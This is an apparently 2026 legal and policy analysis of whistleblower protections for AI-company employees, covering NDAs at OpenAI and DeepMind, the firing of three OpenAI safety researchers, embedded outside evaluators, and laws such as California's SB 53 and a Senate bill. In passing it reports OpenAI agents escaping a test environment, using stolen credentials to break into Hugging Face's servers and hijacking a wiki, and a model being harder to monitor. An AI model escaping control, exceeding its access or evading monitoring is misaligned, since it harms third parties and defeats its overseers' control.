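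In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dated 1 July 2024, whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI's agreements discouraged employees and investors from raising concerns with regulators (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). They asked the commissioners to approve an investigation immediately and to check whether OpenAI's recent changes complied with SEC rules (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, told Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not seem to have announced any penalty against OpenAI.

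### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some London employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had contracts that barred them from criticising Google indefinitely, even after they left. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

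*Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the resignations of two DeepMind researchers in October over Google's military work prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts. Dozens of people discussed the clause on an internal platform. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that some criticised it openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

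Google said it did not enforce the ban against former employees, had dropped it from new hires' contracts, and had always encouraged open discussion of safety. Staff wanted the ban removed from existing contracts too. One told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

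The employee had a good point. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by releasing everyone in a single letter, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff. An English court might hold Google to a clear promise that a former employee had relied on, but a statement that a company doesn't enforce a term may describe only its past practice.

The reports don't mention any threat to the DeepMind employees' equity. Many of them signed the clause as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). They seem to have less to lose than the employees who left OpenAI did, though they would still have to worry about a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies.

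### Legal limits in the United States

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if the public interest in striking it down clearly outweighs the reasons for upholding it. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company found that its client's oil well slanted under a neighbour's land, and told the neighbour. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the client's confidentiality agreement with the company. But in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), another appeals court ruled against an employee who had copied tens of thousands of documents, because she had taken far more than she needed to expose the alleged fraud.

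This rule could protect someone who reveals a danger that breaks no law. But employees find out whether it protects them only after they have spoken and the company has sued them or kept their money. Wigand's case might have produced a clear ruling on health hazards, but it ended before a court issued one.

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. It first enforced the rule in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a warning that employees could lose their jobs for discussing internal investigations without permission. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over confidentiality agreements with clients.

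The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. Even J.P. Morgan's penalty, however, would have been only about 0.02% of OpenAI's value in May 2024, which was about $80 billion. The rule would help an AI safety researcher who told the SEC that a company had misled investors about a danger, but it would not protect the warning if the researcher gave it to a newspaper or if nobody had misled investors.

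The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidential reports to officials and lawyers, or in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from the employee or contractor who signed, though they can still sue for ordinary damages. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures about hazards that are legal, and it doesn't apply to a promise never to criticise a company, because that promise doesn't concern trade secrets.

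In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' right to organise, severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. In a case about a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb, it held that merely offering laid-off workers such an agreement was illegal. As IT Brew (2024) noted, the decision doesn't apply to supervisors, which may exclude many senior researchers. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly, so employees would be unwise to rely on the ruling. The underlying law also mainly covers pay and working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court refused to protect television technicians who had attacked their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute, and a warning about an AI model could go unprotected for the same reason.

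In California, where OpenAI is based, separation agreements since 2022 may not stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment. Employers must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have just met that requirement. California's AI safety law, SB 53, restricts contracts that would stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage is too high. They add that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

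### Whether British law would void DeepMind's clause

British law is more helpful to the DeepMind employees. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a term in an employment contract or exit agreement is void insofar as it bars a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A danger to anyone's health or safety counts, even if it breaks no law.

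Workers can most easily get this protection by telling their employer or a suitable regulator. Those who tell a newspaper are protected only if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, are not acting for personal gain, and are acting reasonably in the circumstances by going to the press. They must usually also have raised the matter with their employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious dangers.

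A DeepMind researcher could therefore have a strong case for speaking publicly if they had evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and their managers had ignored it. But the Act protects disclosures of information, so the clause could still apply to criticism that rests on opinion. A researcher who thinks Google shouldn't work for the military, for example, may have no danger to disclose that isn't already public. In 2025 Parliament also passed restrictions on agreements that hide harassment or discrimination, but these don't cover agreements that hide dangerous products.

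| Legal limit | Protects a warning about a danger that breaks no law? | Protects telling the press? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy in US contract law | Possibly | Possibly |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No | No |
| Labour board's 2023 ruling | Only if it concerns working conditions | Sometimes |
| California's law on separation agreements | No | Yes, about unlawful acts at work |
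| California's SB 53 | Yes, for certain employees and catastrophic risks | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if it endangers health or safety | Yes, under stricter conditions |

Congress was still considering broader protection for AI employees in August 2026.

### Employers' reasons, and the comparison with tobacco

Employers have some good reasons for these terms, such as avoiding public quarrels and protecting trade secrets. A company that pays severance it doesn't owe can fairly ask for something in return. An AI developer may also know things that would help criminals or hostile governments.

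Those reasons support confidentiality and a limited promise in exchange for extra money, but they don't justify taking back pay that someone has already earned. In contract law a promise generally needs something new in return, and letting people keep their own property usually doesn't count. OpenAI's condition was that employees sign a release, and few people would expect a release to contain a lifelong ban on criticism. That weakens any argument that employees accepted the ban when they joined. A confidentiality agreement already covers secrets, so the need to protect dangerous information doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause either.

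Brown & Williamson had leverage over Wigand because his family urgently needed his severance pay and medical cover. Kokotajlo's family depended less on his OpenAI equity, but it was worth nearly seven times Wigand's annual salary. Wigand's benefits ended on a known date, whereas OpenAI could have kept its leverage until former employees sold their equity, and it controlled when they could sell.

Brown & Williamson demanded its strictest agreement from Wigand, an executive it had reason to fear. OpenAI put the same pressure on ordinary departing employees, including some who may have had nothing damaging to reveal. OpenAI's contracts are better evidence than Wigand's of how many employees a company can keep quiet, but they don't show how many of those employees had something important to say.

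Brown & Williamson kept suing Wigand for more than a year after his main allegations were public, while OpenAI backed down within six days of the publicity about its agreements. OpenAI's staff were angry about the agreements, and the company could not easily replace researchers whom competitors wanted to hire. A company that depended less on its employees' goodwill might have held out longer.

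## Dismissals and public warnings at AI developers in 2026

OpenAI's need to keep its researchers helped end its 2024 exit agreements, but the company still fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

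### The three safety researchers

In July, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

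OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what the three did. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

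The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had published their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied sharing information with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also posted a short account on social media. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, quotes Balesni's account of what OpenAI told him.

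| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
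| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits.

The main disagreement about Korbak is whether he broke a clear rule. OpenAI said its policies were clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing them "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the relevant policies and their dates, which it could do without revealing any secrets. It has better reasons not to describe the information itself. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report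 that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would presumably interest competitors.

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, so outsiders have no document to check. OpenAI does not have to prove its account unless the researchers sue, because an American employer can usually dismiss people without a good reason. None of the three seems to have announced a lawsuit by early December.

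Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send it a demand for transparency. The outcome is unclear. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both inquiries concerned the companies' AI systems and safety practices rather than the firings.

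Korbak and colleagues also wrote that the firings had made employees still at the company afraid to speak. They argued that if people can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, employees have to guess what is allowed. This is plausible, and fear of retaliation keeps many workers quiet in other industries. But the three had left the company and had an interest in the claim, and nobody has published evidence of how many employees stopped raising concerns. Before the firings, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the development of advanced AI. A similar petition now would be a rough test of whether employees have become more cautious.

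### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who led its product policy team, in January. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February that she had objected to a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her the reason for her dismissal was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

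There is too little public evidence to choose between these explanations. Like Glenn Evers, who DuPont said had lost his job in a restructuring, Beiermeister had mainly her own account to offer against a company that held the records. Many whistleblower laws would not have protected her objections anyway, because the product may have been legal.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September after four months. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity by leaving. Employees often have to stay for a year before any equity vests, so he may have lost it because he left early rather than because he spoke. By contrast, OpenAI had threatened to take equity that Daniel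 Kokotajlo had already earned.

It is unclear which agreements Coxon had signed. A confidentiality agreement might not have mattered much, since his warning did not depend on a secret document or an undisclosed incident. A non-disparagement clause could have covered his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", but Anthropic does not seem to have taken action against him.

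Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). Coxon accused leading AI companies of racing ahead despite the danger. Because these companies openly discuss catastrophic risks, he had no denial to expose comparable to the one in Jeffrey Wigand's case, where Wigand could contradict what his chief executive had told Congress about nicotine.

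Reuters reported that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff. Within days, dozens of members called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and other members proposed a special committee. But Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat told Solender that such extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility.

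Coxon probably deserves credit for the timing of this attention, but not for all of it. Congress had known about the Hugging Face attack since July, when Senate Majority Leader John Thune said he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while".

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify on 5 October at the request of the New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied.

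Menin had proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any fines that AI companies paid after a reported violation. Coxon would not have qualified for a share, or for the SEC's rewards, because he had not reported a violation.

### Whether the law should protect disclosures to safety groups

Whistleblower law might not have protected the three OpenAI researchers, though many people called them whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not when they disclose information to the press or to private third parties such as an AI safety organisation. He knew of no other law that would protect these disclosures, and thought that there probably shouldn't be one. In the comments, which Nolan quotes in full,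 Bullock cautioned that he didn't yet know what the researchers had shared or whether the firings were justified.

Korbak and Balesni said they had been doing their jobs with the company's approval, and did not claim a right to leak. If they were right, they had made no unauthorised disclosures, and California's list of permitted recipients might not matter much. It would matter more to an employee who secretly gave METR evidence of a danger because managers had ignored it.

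The best argument for protecting that employee is that outside experts may understand the evidence better than a regulator and act on it sooner. Nolan reports that independent researchers revealed how OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The company had reportedly known about the hijacking for months. The Gutierrez decision on the Los Alamos laboratory is a precedent because it protected disclosures to a campaign group.

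The case against protecting disclosures to private safety organisations is that these groups may pass secrets to competitors, or store them so poorly that criminals or foreign governments can steal them. An official who leaks a trade secret can go to prison, but a small nonprofit may have made no promise to keep it confidential. A law would also have to define a safety organisation, or anyone could set one up to collect secrets. METR is one of the most established of these groups, but Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR acknowledges its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

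A narrower law could avoid most of these problems. It could protect confidential disclosures to government-approved evaluators, provided that the information concerns a serious danger and the evaluators have agreed to keep technical secrets. An employee could then get expert help without publishing anything. The government would have to judge which evaluators are competent and independent, which may be hard in such a small field.

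### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to offer an authorised alternative, in which outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they find. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of such evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

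Anthropic started first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company said it could not publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

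A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the access it offered was much narrower than Altman had promised, though this doesn't show that the firings were the reason.

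The published terms for three of the arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

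OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. In return, the assessors can tell readers about some of the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access requests OpenAI refused. A company has less to gain from removing a finding if it can't hide that it removed something.

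The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. As Kwon and Casper found, outsiders already have few ways to learn about systems that a developer uses only internally. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the managers will see them. But the public will not learn about a danger in such a model from Transluce's report.

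The arrangements are less useful to an employee with something to disclose. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

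If 3M had let in an outside toxicologist on these terms in 1999, Richard Purdy could not have confided in the toxicologist without 3M's approval or knowledge. But a toxicologist with access to the files might have found the 1970s animal studies that nobody had shown Kris Hansen. Outsiders with inside access can therefore find hazards that individual employees don't know about, even when the arrangement gives those employees no safe way to speak.

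Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

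Gyges's more basic objection to METR's role at Anthropic was that the company can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't remove its government supervisors. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company or financial dependence on it, but these conditions don't give them a right to stay. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its conclusions without being asked.

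It is too early to know whether this happens, because Transluce's six weeks began only in early December and Apollo's four months run into 2027. Their reports should show how much OpenAI withheld, but not how many employees wanted to speak to an assessor and decided against it.

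## AI whistleblower laws and bills tested against the earlier record

An AI company employee who can't safely confide in an outside assessor can still go to the government. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees who do. New York and the European Union protect others, and Congress is considering a national law. These rules address several problems that tobacco and chemical employees faced earlier.

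### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

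California law lets any employee report a violation of any law, including SB 53, to the government or a superior. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so employees can report those statements. A similar rule for tobacco would have let Jeffrey Wigand tell the state that his company was misleading the public about nicotine.

Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and killing someone. LawAI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors do not qualify, though developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The California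 Legislature amended the bill to remove them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had also weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

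- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The single-incident rule would have excluded the main chemical hazards in the earlier cases. PFOS built up slowly in almost everyone's blood, and no single incident would have injured 50 people. LawAI's equivalent example for AI is a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times.

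Covered employees can report these dangers to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but the law doesn't protect an employee who tells that office about a danger that doesn't involve a legal violation. It also doesn't expressly protect employees who tell the public, even in an emergency.

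Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must update the employee every month and share the reports at least every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. Monthly updates might have shown Glenn Evers sooner that DuPont was not acting on his complaint. But if few people can use the channel, a company can probably guess who wrote an anonymous report.

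Under SB 53, an employee needs to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and the company must then prove its innocent explanation by clear and convincing evidence. The text of the law, as published by FindLaw, also lets a judge block the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This protection is stronger than under the environmental statutes, where an employer can suspend OSHA's order just by objecting. The maximum fine for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations.

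SB 53 also does less than the Toxic Substances Control Act to make companies report dangers. 3M had to tell the EPA about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, so the agency received Kris Hansen's results without a whistleblower. An AI developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. Large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, which may reveal some dangers earlier. Otherwise, SB 53 relies on employees to report dangers that have not yet caused harm.

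### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law covers current and former employees and contractors. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that a significant danger to one person can be enough. Employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, and they have two years to sue. The RAISE Act, the AI safety law that New York passed in 2025, does not seem to have added whistleblower protections. Most leading American AI developers are based in California, so New York's law helps fewer of their employees.

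Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This extension took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office had opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, so people who used it before the extension had less certain protection.

The directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. LawAI considers protecting relatives important because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. People can go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities have not acted within three months, or six in some cases. The employer then has to justify any action it took against the whistleblower.

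A whistleblower must normally have a breach of EU law to report. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could itself be a breach. Geography is a larger problem, because a researcher fired in San Francisco could hardly use a German or French employment law to get the job back, and Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British law.

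### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, would cover employees and contractors throughout the country, including former ones. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
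- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system

The second category uses the same threshold as the law that already protects federal employees such as the EPA scientists. In a letter supporting the bill, 22 groups argued that insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley.

A whistleblower who won would get their job back, with double back pay and compensation. Employees would first complain to the Labor Department, and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days.

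The bill has a flaw in its deadline. A whistleblower has up to six years to sue in court, but only after complaining to the department, and the bill takes its rules for those complaints from an aviation safety law that allows just 90 days. Congress has already had to double the same 90-day deadline in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

In mid-June, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill only as introduced. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but Congress does not seem to have adopted the amendment by early December. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

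*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, has a whistleblower section with the same recipients and complaint procedure. It would also protect the kinds of disclosure that federal employees can already make, giving a private AI researcher rights closer to those of an EPA toxicologist. However, the draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override covered SB 53's employee protections, Californians could lose their right to an anonymous internal channel.

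*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three newer proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The comparison concentrates on testing, licensing and liability and mentions no whistleblower terms, so it is unclear whether any of the proposals would protect employees.

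### The rules compared

| Feature | California's SB 53 | New York's general law | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered persons | Employees, but only some for dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors, current and former | Almost anyone with a work connection, and relatives at risk | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| Protected content | Legal violations and catastrophic risks | Legal violations and substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws | Federal violations, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses |
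| Permitted recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and some colleagues | Superiors and public bodies | Employer, authorities and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors and internal investigators |
| Deadline | None of its own | 2 years | Set by each country | 90 days |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the employer | Ordinary civil standard | Employer must justify its action | Same as SB 53 |
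| Waivers and forced arbitration | No express ban | No express ban | Both banned | Both banned |
| Confidentiality agreements | Developer may not make or enforce one that blocks a covered employee's protected report | Not mentioned | Cannot block a necessary report | Cannot waive the right to report, but companies may still write them |
| Rewards | None | None | None | None |

The tobacco and chemical cases, together with the statistical studies of whistleblower laws, support some of these features much better than others:

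| Feature | What the record suggests | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Covered persons | Laws should cover contractors and former staff, because Tyrone Hayes worked under a research contract and Brown & Williamson sued Wigand after he had left. | Good evidence of a gap, but from few cases |
| Protected content | Laws should cover legal hazards, because companies could lawfully sell products that their own scientists thought dangerous. | Strong on the need, weak on whether more people would have spoken |
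| Permitted recipients | A regulator is enough if it has power over the hazard, but the FDA had none over tobacco and the public learned more from the press and the courts. | Fairly strong, from several well-documented cases |
| Deadline | Ninety days is too short, since a third of the employees who lost Sarbanes-Oxley cases before a judge had missed that deadline. | Strong for fraud complaints, and probably true of hazards |
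| Burden of proof | An easier burden may help in court, but OSHA did not uphold a larger share of complaints under the laws that have one. | Weak, because the cases under each law differ |
| Waivers and forced arbitration | Bans are sensible, because Wigand signed his strictest agreement when his family needed health insurance. | Weak, since nobody has compared outcomes with and without a ban |
| Confidentiality agreements | Limiting them leads to more complaints and inspections. | Moderate, from several studies of laws that mainly concern unlawful conduct |
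| Rewards | Money brings out more reports of fraud, but it can't help with a legal hazard if the reward is a share of a penalty. | Good for fraud, very little for hazards |

The evidence is therefore better for limiting confidentiality agreements than for changing the burden of proof, although Congress has given more attention to the burden of proof. SB 53 limits these agreements more strongly than the Senate bill because it forbids developers to make agreements that stop employees from talking to regulators. Under the Senate bill, a company could still give departing employees such an agreement. A court would refuse to enforce the restriction, but an employee who did not know this might stay quiet.

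### Warning a regulator of a danger that breaks no law

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model could disable hospital networks across a region if a criminal told it to. She thinks hundreds of patients might die. Her managers thank her but keep the release date. No law forbids the release. She writes to CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, and the company fires her.

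SB 53 might not protect her. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a criminal would be directing it. LawAI notes that this exclusion applies to attacks of any size. If she were a covered employee and the model could carry out the attack by itself, she would have a good case.

She might have a stronger complaint if the company had violated its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. If the framework said the company would not release a model with these abilities, the release would violate SB 53, and any employee could report it to the government. Richard Purdy could similarly complain that 3M was failing to report the risks of a chemical it could legally sell.

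The Senate bill would probably protect her, because hundreds of deaths from a known weakness is a substantial and specific danger. But the bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to such a danger, so her position would be weaker if she had written to CAISI before her managers had time to act. They had already decided to go ahead, and she needs only a reasonable belief that this was the wrong response.

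If she worked in New York, state law would probably protect her because she had told her employer first. In an EU country, she would have to argue that the company had broken its duty to mitigate systemic risks.

Even if she keeps her job, her report may not delay the release. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Wigand's help to the FDA had the same limitation, because the agency turned out to have no power over tobacco. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals could therefore help whistleblowers even if they contain no whistleblower terms, because they would let an agency respond to a warning by blocking the model.

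### Telling an outside evaluator

If the researcher instead wrote to METR, a private evaluator, without her managers' permission, she would give up whatever protection SB 53, New York's law or the Senate bill might have offered for sending the same message to the government. None of the three lists private evaluators among the people she can tell.

The EU directive offers a possible solution by letting a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed METR, an employee could report a breach of the AI Act to METR with full protection. American companies could voluntarily set up a similar arrangement by promising in their contracts not to punish anyone who uses it. Such an arrangement would also have prevented much of the argument over OpenAI's October dismissals, which was partly about what staff could tell outside safety organisations.

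The question will soon affect more employees. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Obernolte's draft would also require large developers to use licensed auditors and give them access to staff, but it doesn't list these auditors among the permitted recipients of disclosures. To claim protection for answering an auditor's questions frankly, an employee would have to argue that she was assisting a government investigation. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem because its evaluators would work for the government.

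The evaluators have little protection. SB 53 gives them none, either for reporting a danger or for helping a government investigation. The Senate bill covers independent contractors, but only against someone who pays them for their work. An evaluator that stays independent by refusing a developer's money would therefore probably have no claim if the developer ended its access.

### Objections and replies

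The objection with the most serious consequences is that a whistleblower could expose a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or details of how the company protects them. A foreign government that stole the weights could run the model itself. The papers Merrell Williams leaked could embarrass Brown & Williamson, but nobody could use them to hurt the public.

The Senate bill limits this risk by protecting only lawful acts and not covering disclosures to the press. A researcher can usually explain what a model does without handing over its weights, and courts have refused to protect an employee who copied far more than she needed. But the bill allows disclosures to any member of Congress, and many congressional offices are poorly equipped to store dangerous technical information. SB 53 also has no confidentiality rules for reports to the attorney general. It would be safer to name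 one office with secure facilities and require everyone else to send technical details there.

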